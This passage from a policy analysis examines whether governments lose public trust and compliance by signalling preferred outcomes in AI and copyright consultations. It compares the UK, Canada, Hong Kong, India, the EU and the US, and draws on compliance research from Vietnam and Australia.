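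The survey also allows a rough comparison of process and outcome. Among people who felt they had a say in what the government did, 69% trusted it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026). Among people who voted for a governing party, and so presumably liked more of its policies, 54% trusted the government, compared with 28% of other people. The gap was much larger for having a say (47 points against 26), but these are correlations, and the two overlap. Among supporters of the governing party, 38% felt they had a say, compared with 25% of other people. Liking the government seems to make people feel heard, much as winning made the Swedish participants think the process was fair.

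In Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,022 British adults, 52% trusted civil servants to tell the truth, but only 14% trusted government ministers. People may therefore be more likely to believe a promise to keep an open mind if it comes from the officials running a consultation than if it comes from the minister who announced a preference.

Trust in the UK government has also moved for reasons unrelated to copyright. The Office for National Statistics' *UK Measures of National Well-being February 2025 release* (2025) put it at 27.9% in December 2024 and January 2025, as the copyright consultation opened. It fell to 21.9% a year later and rose to 29.2% in March 2026, according to Research Live's *UK public more at home in local areas, ONS data shows*. Ministers dropped their preference that month, but few people would have followed the dispute closely enough to affect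 a national figure. All these surveys sampled the general public, so they are weak evidence of how far musicians, publishers or AI firms trusted ministers.

### How much of the British reaction each explains

Dislike of the proposal can account for almost all of the opposition to the opt-out exception. The 95% of online respondents who chose an option without a new exception were asked which policy they wanted. In the earlier consultation, in 2021, officials named no preferred option, and the creative industries still fought the exception that ministers then chose. The comparison is rough, because that exception was harsher on right holders and fewer people had heard of generative AI. But it seems unlikely that creators would have accepted an opt-out in 2025 even if ministers had not announced a preference for it.

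The Swedish results suggest a range for how much the process added to creators' unwillingness to accept the policy. The procedure accounted for about 5% of the two effects combined in the random sample of adults, 20% at the railway station and 35% where organisers helped the losing side. The UK share is probably in the upper half of that range, because ministers appeared to take a side, though far more mildly than the organisers who forced a second vote.

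The process probably explains more of the damage to trust in ministers than dislike of the proposal does, given what Terwel's students thought of a board before they had seen its advice. The consultation survey did not measure trust, so its results cannot confirm this. Ministers' admission that stating the preference was a mistake doesn't confirm it either, since they could have regretted it because it damaged trust or because it gave their opponents something to attack.

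Officials could get some of the missing evidence from responses they already hold. Roughly 300 online respondents chose the opt-out exception. If a fair number of them also complained that ministers had made up their minds, dislike of the outcome could not explain those complaints. A lack of complaints from this group would prove little, because people who get the outcome they want tend to overlook an unfair process.

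A recovery in trust after ministers withdrew their preference in March 2026 would be consistent with both distrust of the process and dislike of the proposal. Creators who had only disliked the proposal should have trusted ministers again, but those who had thought the consultation was a sham could also have changed their minds on seeing that it had an effect.

A better test would be an experiment in which some participants read a consultation paper favouring the opt-out exception and others read one favouring mandatory licensing. Participants would be asked separately about ministers' competence and honesty. If creators trusted ministers less after reading that the government favoured licensing, dislike of the proposal would be an unlikely explanation.

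## AI consultations in other countries compared

No government has run an experiment on how announcing a preferred outcome affects trust, but several have consulted on AI while revealing very different amounts about what they wanted. Among five consultations held between 2024 and 2026, the loudest complaints about process came where officials had named no option. If announcing a preference reduced trust, the governments that signalled most strongly should have faced the most complaints. Canada asked open questions about its next AI strategy, and more than 160 organisations and experts signed a letter denouncing the process and refusing to take part. Hong Kong announced the copyright exception it wanted, and copyright owners attacked the exception but said little against the consultation.

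### The United States, India and the European Union

On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and told officials to write an action plan. Two weeks later they asked the public what to put in it. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) said the plan would sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. Respondents could send up to 15 pages on almost any AI subject, including risk and regulation, but Trump had already settled the direction, which makes this a decision in principle on the five-degree scale.

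NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, posted 10,068 of them. According to Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*, companies, public bodies and non-profits generally wanted the plan to prioritise risk management and human rights. The administration still put cutting regulation first in the plan it published in July 2025. Few respondents seem to have attacked the request itself. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington group that wants AI rules based on human rights, announced its support for the request in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* and prepared ten recommendations.

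India's industry department, the DPIIT, consulted on a much more specific idea. A committee formed in April 2025 had considered how AI developers should pay for the works they train on. It rejected both a free exception, which technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Its tentative preferred option, for which it gave reasons, was a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed but would have to pay royalties under a statutory scheme, as LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reported.

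The department gave people 30 days to respond to the committee's working paper, then added another 30 after SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, asked for more time (BestMediaInfo, *DPIIT pushes deadline for AI and copyright feedback to February 6*). SFLC.in then objected to the policy because creators could neither opt in nor opt out (SFLC.in, *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*).

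The European Commission has consulted on copyright and AI in two rounds. From 13 May to 25 June 2026 it ran a call for evidence on a law provisionally titled "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation". Officials suggested several possible measures, including more information about training content, mediation in licensing disputes and steps towards paying creators. Wolters Kluwer's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* noted that they had not committed to legislating. The Commission received 442 responses, which MLex, a regulatory news service, called "stubbornly divided".

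The second round ran from 29 September to 3 November and targeted particular groups, including right holders, AI providers and consumer organisations. The European Commission launched it with *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, a notice that still left open whether the law needed strengthening.

The Commission offered several options and favoured none, but some readers concluded that it had already chosen to legislate. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* described the call for evidence as formal confirmation that a new law was on the way. ITIF, an American technology think tank, wrote more cautiously in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that the initiative "appears to contemplate" further legislation. Their suspicion is understandable, since officials had named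 the directive before consulting on whether it was needed.

The Commission was less clear about whom a new law would favour. It wanted to improve creators' pay and also make it easier for AI companies to obtain protected works. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European think tank Open Future, argues that these aims conflict. While the Commission pursues both, creators and developers can each hope that the law will favour them. Any distrust may come later, when officials publish a proposal that favours one group.

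### The five side by side

The table orders the consultations from the weakest official signal to the strongest.

| Consultation | Stage | Signal in the official documents | Time allowed | Responses | What followed | Complaints about the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AI strategy, 2025 | Call for evidence | No option named | 31 days | About 11,300 participants, 83% of them individuals | A strategy with no AI-specific regulation | A boycott and a rival consultation |
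| EU, copyright and AI, 2026 | Call for evidence, then a targeted consultation | Several options, none favoured | 43 days, then 35 | 442 in the first round, from industry, consumer groups and public bodies | A possible proposal in 2027 | Too few categories for researchers and users |
| Hong Kong, copyright and AI, 2024 | Proposal, before any draft law | Tentative preferred option, with reasons | Two months | 62, of which 24 came from copyright owners | The government kept the exception and set conditions | None prominent |
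| India, copyright and AI, 2025–26 | Proposal, before any draft law | Tentative preferred option, with reasons | 30 days, then 30 more | No count found | No final decision found | Too little time |
| US, AI action plan, 2025 | Call for evidence | Decision in principle | 37 days | 10,068, from companies, public bodies, non-profits and individuals | A plan that put cutting regulation first | None prominent |

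Complaints about the process were weaker in countries where the official signal was stronger, the opposite of what one would expect if the claim about early announcements were true. This pattern depends on how one classifies Canada. Its official documents named no option, but its AI minister had said he wanted to put less emphasis on preventing harm. If one gave his remarks more weight than the documents, Canada would be grouped with the United States and the pattern would mostly disappear.

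The contrast between the United States and Canada is still informative, because both governments wanted faster adoption and fewer obstacles for companies. American respondents had little reason to feel misled, since the president had signed an order stating this goal. Canadian officials presented their consultation as a way for citizens to help shape the strategy, so people who thought the direction was settled could feel deceived as well as overruled. Bies's survey, in which people judged a procedure partly by how sincere the decision-maker seemed, fits this explanation. But one supportive American group is weak evidence, and people who saw no point in writing to the Trump administration may have stayed silent.

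Canada and India both began with consultations of about a month, and critics in both countries asked for more time. India doubled the period, while Canada kept its deadline for the public. The extension delayed the Indian government by a month without committing it to changing its policy, much like the delay that helped persuade a judge that Ofsted had an open mind. SFLC.in then submitted detailed objections. It might have done so anyway, but the Canadian groups that were refused an extension did not submit any.

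### Canada: distrust without a stated preference

Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), held a consultation on AI from 1 to 31 October 2025. It asked how the country could speed up the safe adoption of AI, help Canadian companies grow, strengthen computing infrastructure and build public trust. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, also appointed a task force of 28 people to write expert reports.

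The signatories of the protest letter included Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section, PEN Canada and dozens of academics. In *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, they asked for a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. They refused to lend legitimacy to "an outcome already decided from behind closed doors".

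The Canadian government had not announced a preferred outcome for its AI consultation, so critics had to infer one. They pointed to survey questions that they thought were leading and put business interests first, the lack of human rights and civil liberties representatives on the task force, the short deadline, and AI minister Evan Solomon's stated intention to stop "over-indexing" on preventing harm. Solomon's statement is stronger evidence of a preferred outcome than the deadline. An open-minded minister in a hurry might also set a short deadline, but he would be less likely to announce how much weight he meant to give to harm before hearing from the people worried about it.

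Some of the distrust came from past experience, which neutral questions could not have changed. The signatories recalled that experts had engaged in good faith with an earlier consultation, on a proposed AI law that never passed, and "have had enough". The legal scholar Teresa Scassa argued in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the lack of consultation on the failed bill should have taught ISED how much people wanted to be heard.

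The government did respond to some criticism. After Black academics complained that the task force had no member from Canada's Black communities, ministers hurriedly added one, a law student. The task force's reports, originally due within a month or so, came out in early February 2026, so the experts in effect got extra time that the public did not. The critics set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until 15 March, weeks after ISED had published its summary of the official one.

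That summary caused a second dispute. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), officials used four large language models to sort about 64,600 answers into themes, and human reviewers then checked and refined the results. Scassa reported that the reviewers aimed for a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses. At a 90% success rate, the models could have misfiled about 6,460 answers.

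In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Attard-Frost objected less to automation than to secrecy about how it worked. ISED had not published the models' instructions or the criteria for sorting answers, so outsiders could not tell how common each view was. Attard-Frost also thought that officials had reduced conflicting demands to a "false consensus".

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Geist (2026) tested this by putting all 32 of the task force's expert reports into two other AI systems, asking for the main themes and disagreements, and comparing the answers with ISED's summary. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the spread of AI and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist found that ISED's summary left out most of this disagreement. Like ISED's, his method relies on AI summaries, which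 can differ for reasons other than bias even when the documents are the same. But ISED had published the reports in full, so anyone can check either account, and Scassa acknowledged that this openness gave the department's critics their best evidence against it.

The summary led Scassa and Geist to opposite conclusions about what would happen next. Many respondents had asked for independent audits, strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for breaking the rules. Geist expected audits and risk-based regulation to become key parts of the strategy. Scassa noted that the summary's conclusion included few commitments beyond clearer rules and voluntary tools, and called this "a rather convenient consensus" around where the government was already heading.

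Scassa's reading turned out to be more accurate. When the strategy came out in June 2026, Geist reported in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026) that the government planned no AI-specific regulation and would rely partly on updated privacy rules.

This outcome makes it more likely that the decision was predetermined, but does not prove it. A government that had listened carefully might also have avoided a new AI law, because its last attempt had failed and some of its experts had warned against broad regulation. The public's answers did not clearly favor one policy either. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, a keyword analysis by the technology news site BetaKit, found that respondents were about as concerned with harms as with economic benefits.

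The government probably did itself more damage by overstating public support for its plan. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, officials called the plan "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". Anyone who had asked for penalties could see that this didn't match their own answer. The government could have acknowledged the calls for regulation and explained why it disagreed.

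### Hong Kong: a stated preference and little protest

In July 2024 the Hong Kong government consulted on the same copyright question that Britain would ask five months later. The two places have similar copyright statutes. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, noted that both governments had "clearly stated their preferred course of legislative action". Hong Kong's officials wanted an exception for text and data mining that covered both commercial and non-commercial use, and promised that it would protect copyright owners' legitimate interests.

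They held three briefings and a public forum, and attended five meetings organised by stakeholders and universities. The 62 written submissions came from 24 copyright owners or their organisations, 11 technology organisations, 7 legal groups or practitioners, and 20 others. Copyright owners generally opposed the exception, arguing that it would interfere with the market for licences and break international rules on copyright exceptions, much as British right holders later did. The Copyright Alliance, an American lobby group, said in its *Public Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the proposal undermined creators' fundamental rights, and these objections were all to the policy.

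In February 2025 Hong Kong officials told the legislature that they would go ahead with the copyright exception. In the Hong Kong Government's *Enhancement of the Copyright Ordinance regarding Protection for Artificial Intelligence Technology Development* (2025), they relied partly on the "general support of most respondents" but gave no totals for and against. If all 24 copyright owners among the 62 respondents opposed the exception, a majority would have required support from at least 32 of the other 38, or 84%. Officials reported that most of those 38 were in favour, which could mean 84% or considerably less.

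Copyright owners still got some of what they wanted. Some had proposed conditions in case the government insisted on an exception. It accepted three of these:

- Owners would be able to opt out.
- The exception would not apply where a relevant licensing scheme was available.
- Developers would have to keep and disclose records of their sources.

The government refused to limit the exception to non-commercial use. The condition on licensing schemes could help copyright owners more than the opt-out exception that British ministers preferred. A songwriter whose work was covered by a suitable scheme would be protected without having to reserve her rights on each website. Officials had said from the start that they would protect owners, so the submissions may not have caused these concessions. But owners could see that the final plan addressed several of their demands.

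Officials also argued that their exception was in line with practice elsewhere because the UK was proposing one with the same scope, although British ministers were still consulting on it. A government that announces a preferred option can therefore influence policy in another country before making its own final decision.

The argument in Hong Kong continued after the government's decision. Officials had hoped to introduce a bill in the first half of 2025. In December 2025, AVIA (2025), a trade body for the Asian video industry, was still examining Hong Kong's "proposed approach" and the challenges it raised. Copyright owners still opposed the exception, but through position papers rather than a public campaign against the consultation.

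Creators in Hong Kong may have protested less partly because they had less opportunity to campaign. British opponents of the opt-out exception persuaded the House of Lords to amend a bill. Hong Kong's legislature has had almost no opposition since 2021, when Beijing restricted elections to candidates vetted as patriots. The national security law of 2020 has also made public criticism of the government riskier. Composers in Hong Kong may therefore have distrusted officials as much as those in London did without saying so in public.

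### How far five cases can go

These five consultations were not a random sample. All of them left documents in English, and Canada's attracted attention partly because people protested against it. An uncontroversial consultation would generate fewer articles and be harder to find. This comparison may also have missed complaints that Hong Kong's creators made in Chinese.

With so few cases, this pattern could be due to chance. Even if complaints had nothing to do with signalling a preferred outcome, there would be a one in five chance that the consultation with the weakest signal drew the loudest protest.

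Public protest is also a poor measure of distrust, because it depends on how many people take part and how willing they are to speak out. Suppose that half of Hong Kong's 62 respondents thought the consultation was a sham, and that one in 50 of those people complained publicly. The expected number of public complaints would be 0.6. If only a tenth of Canada's 11,300 participants thought the same and were equally likely to complain, there would be about 23. Canada would look far more distrustful, although distrust was five times as common in Hong Kong. (The shares are invented.)

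The number of responses to a consultation doesn't show how much people trust it, because people write to governments that alarm them as well as to those they trust. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) took the volume of comments as a sign of deep public interest in AI, and ISED described its consultation as the largest in its history. The Canadian count did not include organisations that joined the boycott, so the official responses probably understate distrust.

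The stakes also differed. Hong Kong, India and the EU consulted on payment for identifiable works, so a publisher could estimate what it might lose and had an obvious reason to concentrate on the policy. Canada and the United States consulted on national strategy, where losses are spread across many people and harder to estimate. A civil liberties group that sees no specific proposal has little to criticise except the questions, the deadline and the choice of experts. Neutral consultations may attract complaints about their process partly for this reason.

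Dislike of the policy could explain much of the protest, as in Britain. The Canadian signatories spent most of their letter on the harms of AI and opposed a strategy focused on adoption. Scassa pointed out that short deadlines hurt small businesses as well as campaigners, but the prominent protests came from people who expected to lose.

Canada's case shows that keeping quiet about a preference does not guarantee trust, and Hong Kong's shows that stating one does not always provoke a public dispute over the process.

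## Whether consulted firms comply

A company's protests are a poor guide to whether it will comply with a rule, since it may comply for fear of a fine or break a rule it has never read. Announcing a preferred outcome early does lasting damage only if the lost trust changes what people do. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with firms that handle dangerous chemicals in northern Vietnam.

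### Three meanings of compliance

Researchers use the word "compliance" for three things. Suppose a law requires AI developers to disclose the sources of their training data. A developer may accept the law, meaning that it thinks it ought to live with the decision. It may obey the law by publishing an accurate list. It may also cooperate with inspectors by opening its records so they can check the list.

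A developer can accept a law, obey it or cooperate with the regulator without doing the others. One that despises the law may publish the required list in full to avoid a fine, and one that praises it in public may leave items out. The Swedish experiments on referendums and expert officials asked people how willing they were to accept a decision, so they measured attitudes rather than the obedience and cooperation a regulator needs.

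Consultation could lead to compliance by several routes. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, distinguish three:

- Consultation may make the regulator seem more legitimate. A firm that has had its say may feel that it ought to follow the rule even when nobody is checking.
- It may inform firms. Those that read a draft know earlier what the rule will require, and break it less often by accident.
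- It may change the rule. Officials who hear that a requirement does not work in a real warehouse can write a better one. They can also give in and write a weaker one, in which case more firms comply only because the rule asks less of them.

Announcing a preferred option early could damage legitimacy if firms conclude that nobody will listen, but it should also let them know sooner what is coming. The risk to compliance therefore depends on whether legitimacy or early information affects compliance more.

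### The Vietnam trial

In 2014 Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. It covered, for example, how far welders had to stay from a storehouse and where workers could wash off splashes. The ministry estimated that fewer than one in ten firms complied with its worker safety rules, according to *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped fund the trial.

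The political scientist Malesky and the management scholar Taussig worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business body partly funded by the state. They found 2,635 suitable firms, of which 1,200 agreed to take part, and assigned them at random to three groups.

| | Comparison group | Information group | Comment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm received | A video about the Chamber's work on draft rules | The draft, a summary of 11 key clauses and a video explaining them | The same as the information group, plus questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it |
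| Firms at the start | 388 | 295 | 517 |
| Had heard of the draft a year later | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Average compliance, counting firms that refused an inspection as zero | 36% | 35% | 40% |

Interviewers visited the firms between October 2014 and January 2015. In April 2015 every firm in the comment group received a report on how the drafters had responded. About 13 months after the first visits, chemical safety specialists who did not know what the researchers were testing visited the firms, offered free advice and asked to inspect the premises. By then some firms had closed, moved or dropped out, and 830 remained.

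At both visits, interviewers asked whether officials understood businesses like the respondent's well enough to regulate them. The share who agreed rose from 49.8% to 73.4% in the comment group, about 24 points. It also rose about 17 points among the other firms, perhaps because all of them had dealt with an unusually attentive Chamber. Being asked to comment therefore raised agreement by about 7 points.

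This question measures confidence in officials' competence, but announcing a preferred outcome is more likely to cast doubt on their integrity. Malesky and Taussig worded the question narrowly because managers in a one-party state might have been guarded in answering a broader one.

The specialists offered the inspection only after a face-to-face interview, and 38% of the remaining firms turned it down. Firms in the comment group were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to let the specialists in. Malesky and Taussig consider this their most reliable test because it records what firms did. But they had not listed it as a measure of compliance in the plan they registered before the trial.

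The specialists then judged how many of the relevant clauses each firm met. Malesky and Taussig report adjusted compliance rates of 42% in the comment group and 36% in the comparison group. The unadjusted gap is four percentage points.

### What the refusals hide

Both figures assume that a firm that refused an inspection complied with nothing. Inspected firms met 61% of the relevant clauses on average, so every 10 additional firms in 100 that agree to an inspection raise a group's score by about 6 points, even if none of them changes how it handles chemicals. The entire gap in compliance could therefore come from the difference in how many firms agreed to inspections.

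Malesky and Taussig tested how the result changes with the assumed compliance of the firms that refused a free adviser. The benefit of being asked to comment stays statistically significant if those firms met up to 32% of the clauses, and it disappears if they met about 60%. The lower figure is more plausible because a firm that refuses free advice probably has something to hide, but nobody inspected these firms.

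Two further comparisons partly avoid the problem. One covers 207 firms in districts where the specialists got into more than 80% of premises, and the other 162 inspected firms matched on size, age, sector and similar traits. Both show the comment group ahead by roughly 5 or 6 points, but the samples are too small to rule out chance. The trial is good evidence that consultation makes firms more cooperative with inspectors, but only suggestive evidence that it makes them comply.

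### Being asked, and seeing a draft

The gains did not come from information. Firms in the information group knew much more about the draft than the comparison group did, but they were no more likely to admit an inspector or comply. Malesky and Taussig also sent 97 of them the report on the drafters' response, which made no detectable difference.

The gains did not come from changes that firms had won to the rule. In the comment group, 72% of firms offered nothing that officials could have used. When Malesky and Taussig removed the other 28%, along with similar firms in the other two groups, the estimated effects grew. Firms' comments led directly to changes in only three cases, yet 91% of the comment group said commenting had improved their opinion of the regulation. The trial cannot show whether a better rule would raise compliance, since all three groups faced the same final text.

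This leaves legitimacy as the most likely route, and an early announcement could damage it. But the firms in the comment group had all seen a detailed draft before anyone asked for their views, and the invitation to comment still worked. On the five-degree scale of signalling, such a draft is a strong signal, close to a decision in principle, because the ministry clearly intended to regulate and only the details were open.

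Firms in the information group learned what the ministry wanted but had no chance to object, so they are the trial's closest test of an announcement without a consultation. They behaved much like the comparison group, so the announcement did no detectable harm, though the benefit of extra information may have offset some. The trial had no group that answered open questions without a draft, so it can't show whether the comment group would have cooperated even more if the ministry had not revealed its plans.

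### When nobody replies

A second study by Malesky and Taussig, *The danger of not listening to firms* (2017), found that taking part in rule-making was associated with higher compliance only among firms that thought the government was responsive. Firms that took part but thought the government was unresponsive complied less than firms that had not taken part.

Malesky's earlier analysis in *The Vietnam Provincial Competitiveness Index 2013*, which Taussig helped to write, gives an idea of the size of the effect. It drew on a survey of 8,093 domestic firms, about 18% of which had commented on a draft regulation in the previous year. Malesky measured compliance with a new labour code by the share of long-term workers who had a formal contract.

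Among firms with similar characteristics, the share of workers under contract was about 3 points lower in those that commented and got no reply than in those that never commented, and about 2 points higher in those that got a reply. Firms that got no reply also had a lower opinion of provincial officials and believed more strongly that these officials used regulations to extract money.

These are correlations and should be interpreted with care. Firms reported their own compliance, and 21% of them skipped the question about contracts. The survey didn't link firms' comments to the labour code, so a firm may have commented on something unrelated, such as fire safety. Firms also chose whether to comment, and those that did already found regulation more burdensome. Commenters who got no reply were also more likely to have a trade union than firms that had not commented.

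The two studies are easy to reconcile, because every firm in the trial's comment group received a reply, tailored if its suggestions were useful. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of asking for comments and replying to them, while the survey included many firms that had heard nothing back. Malesky and Taussig had planned to vary the drafters' responsiveness at random, but too few firms made substantive comments. Only the trial is experimental, so the harm from not replying is less certain than the benefit from asking for comments and replying to them.

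The two groups may also have had different expectations. The trial's firms answered questions on a tablet brought to their door, while about 60% of the survey's commenters had gone to a meeting between business and government. People who make that effort probably expect more in return, which would fit the laboratory finding that being consulted can raise hopes and deepen disappointment.

### Consulting online, and consulting a few

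Visiting 517 firms is expensive, and governments hold most AI consultations online. In the 2013 survey, 67% of firms that commented at a business meeting got a response, compared with 43% of those that used an online forum, so firms that comment online are more likely to be ignored.

In a small trial in Thailand, Hicken, Malesky and colleagues recruited 90 small hotels affected by a draft licensing rule (*Scaling Effective Regulatory Consultation in Emerging Economies Through Crowdsourced Co-Creation*). All 90 could comment online, and the researchers invited 43 to a video session in which a lawyer explained the draft and helped them improve their comments. The invited hotels wrote clearer and more practical comments, and their views of the government as a regulator improved more than those of the other hotels.

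*Digital consultation of firms and perception of government's regulatory legitimacy* (Hicken, Malesky and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, described the improvement in views of the regulator as statistically weaker. It left the effect on compliance to a future study. A lawyer's help may make a consultation feel more serious, but nobody yet knows whether it made the hotels more likely to comply with fire safety rules.

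Governments might also gain some trust from firms they never consult. Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers*, showed 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City real revisions to the chemicals rule. Some revisions came from other firms' comments and some from safety experts. The managers, who didn't know the source, were 21% more likely to approve of a change that other firms had suggested.

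The preference appeared mainly among managers asked to think about worker safety. Managers asked to think about profits showed little of it, which suggests that the firms' comments had improved the rule and not just made it cheaper to follow. Other managers, who were told that fellow firms had shaped the changes, thought state regulation was less corrupt but did not like the changes any more. A start-up that never answers an AI consultation might react the same way to news that similar companies had influenced the rule.

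### Trust between inspectors and firms

A company forms its opinion of a regulator mostly from years of inspections, and a consultation adds little to it. Much of the early research on this looked at Australian nursing homes. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 small organisations and compared their answers with inspection records. Executives who thought inspectors would probably detect a breach complied somewhat better. The expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference.

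If punishment has so little effect on compliance, trust might explain part of it. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) used inspections of 410 nursing homes in 1987 and interviews with their directors, and found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend that regulators start with dialogue and trust, and turn to punishment if a firm abuses that trust. However, poor compliance may also partly cause distrust, because inspectors were more distrustful of homes already at risk of giving poor care.

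The inspectors' manner also affected compliance. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), compliance fell in homes whose inspectors stigmatised them for breaking the rules. It improved where inspectors condemned the breach without writing off the home, but this approach had no effect unless the home and the inspection team already had some connection. Most AI developers have no such history with an inspector, so the approach may achieve less at first for a new AI regulator.

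Murphy's *The role of trust in nurturing compliance* uses a survey of 2,292 Australian taxpayers whom the authorities had accused of tax avoidance. She argues that legal threats cost more than other approaches and sometimes fail to make people comply, and that trust has to be part of the explanation. Because the survey was taken after the accusations, it cannot establish whether distrust led people to avoid tax or the accusations made them distrustful.

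None of this research involved a minister announcing a preferred option. A firm may trust the inspector it has known for ten years and still think that ministers wrote the rule to benefit its competitors. An inspector's conduct could therefore repair some of the damage from a poor consultation or undo the goodwill from a good one.

### Who would have to comply in the copyright dispute

The Vietnamese firms and the nursing homes faced rules they had to obey, whereas the aggrieved creators in the British copyright dispute were people a rule is meant to benefit.

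| Stakeholder | What the opt-out exception would have asked | How lost trust could show |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers (regulated) | Respect opt-outs and be open about sources | Vague disclosure, slow answers to inspectors, training abroad |
| Writers, musicians and publishers (protected) | Nothing compulsory, though they would have had to reserve their works to keep control of them | Lawsuits, lobbying, refusal to license, refusal to use the opt-out tool |

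A songwriter who thinks the consultation was a sham has no new duties, so she cannot show her distrust by failing to comply. She can sue a developer, support a campaign or turn down a licensing deal. Creators did most of these things in 2025, but this is weak evidence that they lost trust, because they also had a financial reason to act. Getty Images had sued Stability AI before the consultation opened.

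Her distrust could still make the rule fail. An opt-out exception depends on right holders reserving their works, reporting developers who ignore the reservations and selling licences. If many musicians refused to use an official registry because they saw it as part of a deal between ministers and technology companies, creators would lose control of their work even if developers complied fully with the law. A study that measured only developers' compliance would not detect this failure.

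The Vietnamese findings also apply only partly to AI developers. Being asked to comment had its largest effects on small and medium-sized firms, which Vietnamese officials rarely consult, while the largest AI companies meet ministers regularly. Chemical accidents injure a firm's own workers and sometimes its owner, so managers had their own reasons to follow the rule. A developer that discloses its sources mostly helps other people, some of whom may then sue it. Malesky and Taussig doubt whether their result extends to rules that benefit people outside the firm.

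### When lost trust changes conduct

In a simple model of when trust could change a firm's decision, the firm obeys a rule if *L* + *q* × *F* ≥ *C*, where *L* is how much the firm would pay to follow a rule it considers legitimate, *q* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty, and *C* is the cost of obeying.

Suppose a start-up would have to spend £5,000 to comply and has a 10% chance of a £30,000 fine if it doesn't. The expected fine is £3,000, so it complies only if *L* is at least £2,000. If a sham consultation cuts *L* from £2,500 to £1,000, the start-up stops complying.

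Now take a large developer for which obeying costs £40 million, with a 50% chance of a £100 million fine. It obeys even if *L* is zero, because the expected fine is £50 million. But if it resents the rule enough to keep poor records and answer inspectors slowly, its chance of being caught might fall to 30%. The expected fine is then £30 million, and disobeying pays. (All these figures are invented, and the nursing-home executives took less notice of penalties than the model assumes.)

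Trust therefore mainly affects how much the large developer cooperates with inspectors, which is also where the Vietnamese evidence is strongest. The table applies this reasoning to four cases.

| Case | Would lost trust weaken compliance? |
|---|---|
| A start-up comments on a costly rule, hears nothing back and rarely sees an inspector | Probably, because little else makes it obey |
| A large developer faces frequent checks that do not depend on its own records | Hardly, because it would be caught whatever it thought of the process |
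| A large developer faces checks that depend on its own records | Possibly, through poor cooperation |
| A songwriter distrusts a rule that binds only developers | No, but she may sue, lobby or refuse to license |

The British government's change of course in March 2026 may yet produce the third case. Some developers had welcomed the opt-out exception and could have planned around it. If ministers eventually require licences for all training, these companies will have both a grievance and a duty to comply. Researchers would then struggle to tell whether distrust or cost caused any slow compliance, because having to pay for material they expected to be free would be reason enough for developers to delay.

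## Reassurances given after a preference has been signalled

Vietnamese officials won cooperation from chemical firms by asking for comments and answering them. British ministers found it harder to win cooperation from creators, who learned which outcome the government preferred before they had commented. From early 2025, ministers told creators that the outcome was still undecided. Australia's government went further and told its artists that the outcome they feared would not happen. Creators in both countries kept campaigning.

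### Why a denial persuades so few people

A minister can deny having decided whether or not the denial is true, and the same goes for the standard statement in a consultation paper that nothing is settled. A songwriter who doubts the denial would learn more from a step that a government planning to go ahead with its preferred option would be unwilling to take.

A government that means its reassurance doesn't expect to face the consequences of breaking it. One that doesn't mean it will still offer it if the benefit of calming critics now is greater than the harm the government would suffer from breaking its word later. Critics such as songwriters can therefore learn something from the reassurance only if that harm would be large enough to deter a government that is bluffing.

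| Step | What it costs ministers to go back on it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that their minds are open | Almost nothing, because nobody can check | A bluffing government would say it too |
| Announcing that they have ruled an option out | Accusations of a broken promise | They can bring the option back under another name |
| Ruling the option out in law | A new bill, with debates and votes that opponents can use | A later parliament can repeal the law |
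| Accepting a legal deadline for a report | A breach of the law, which a court could declare | They must publish something, but need not decide anything |
| Publishing an assessment of every option | Having to defend a choice that their own figures do not support | The figures may be too uncertain to rule anything out |
| Handing the question to an independent body | Having to overrule it in public | If it only advises, they can ignore it |

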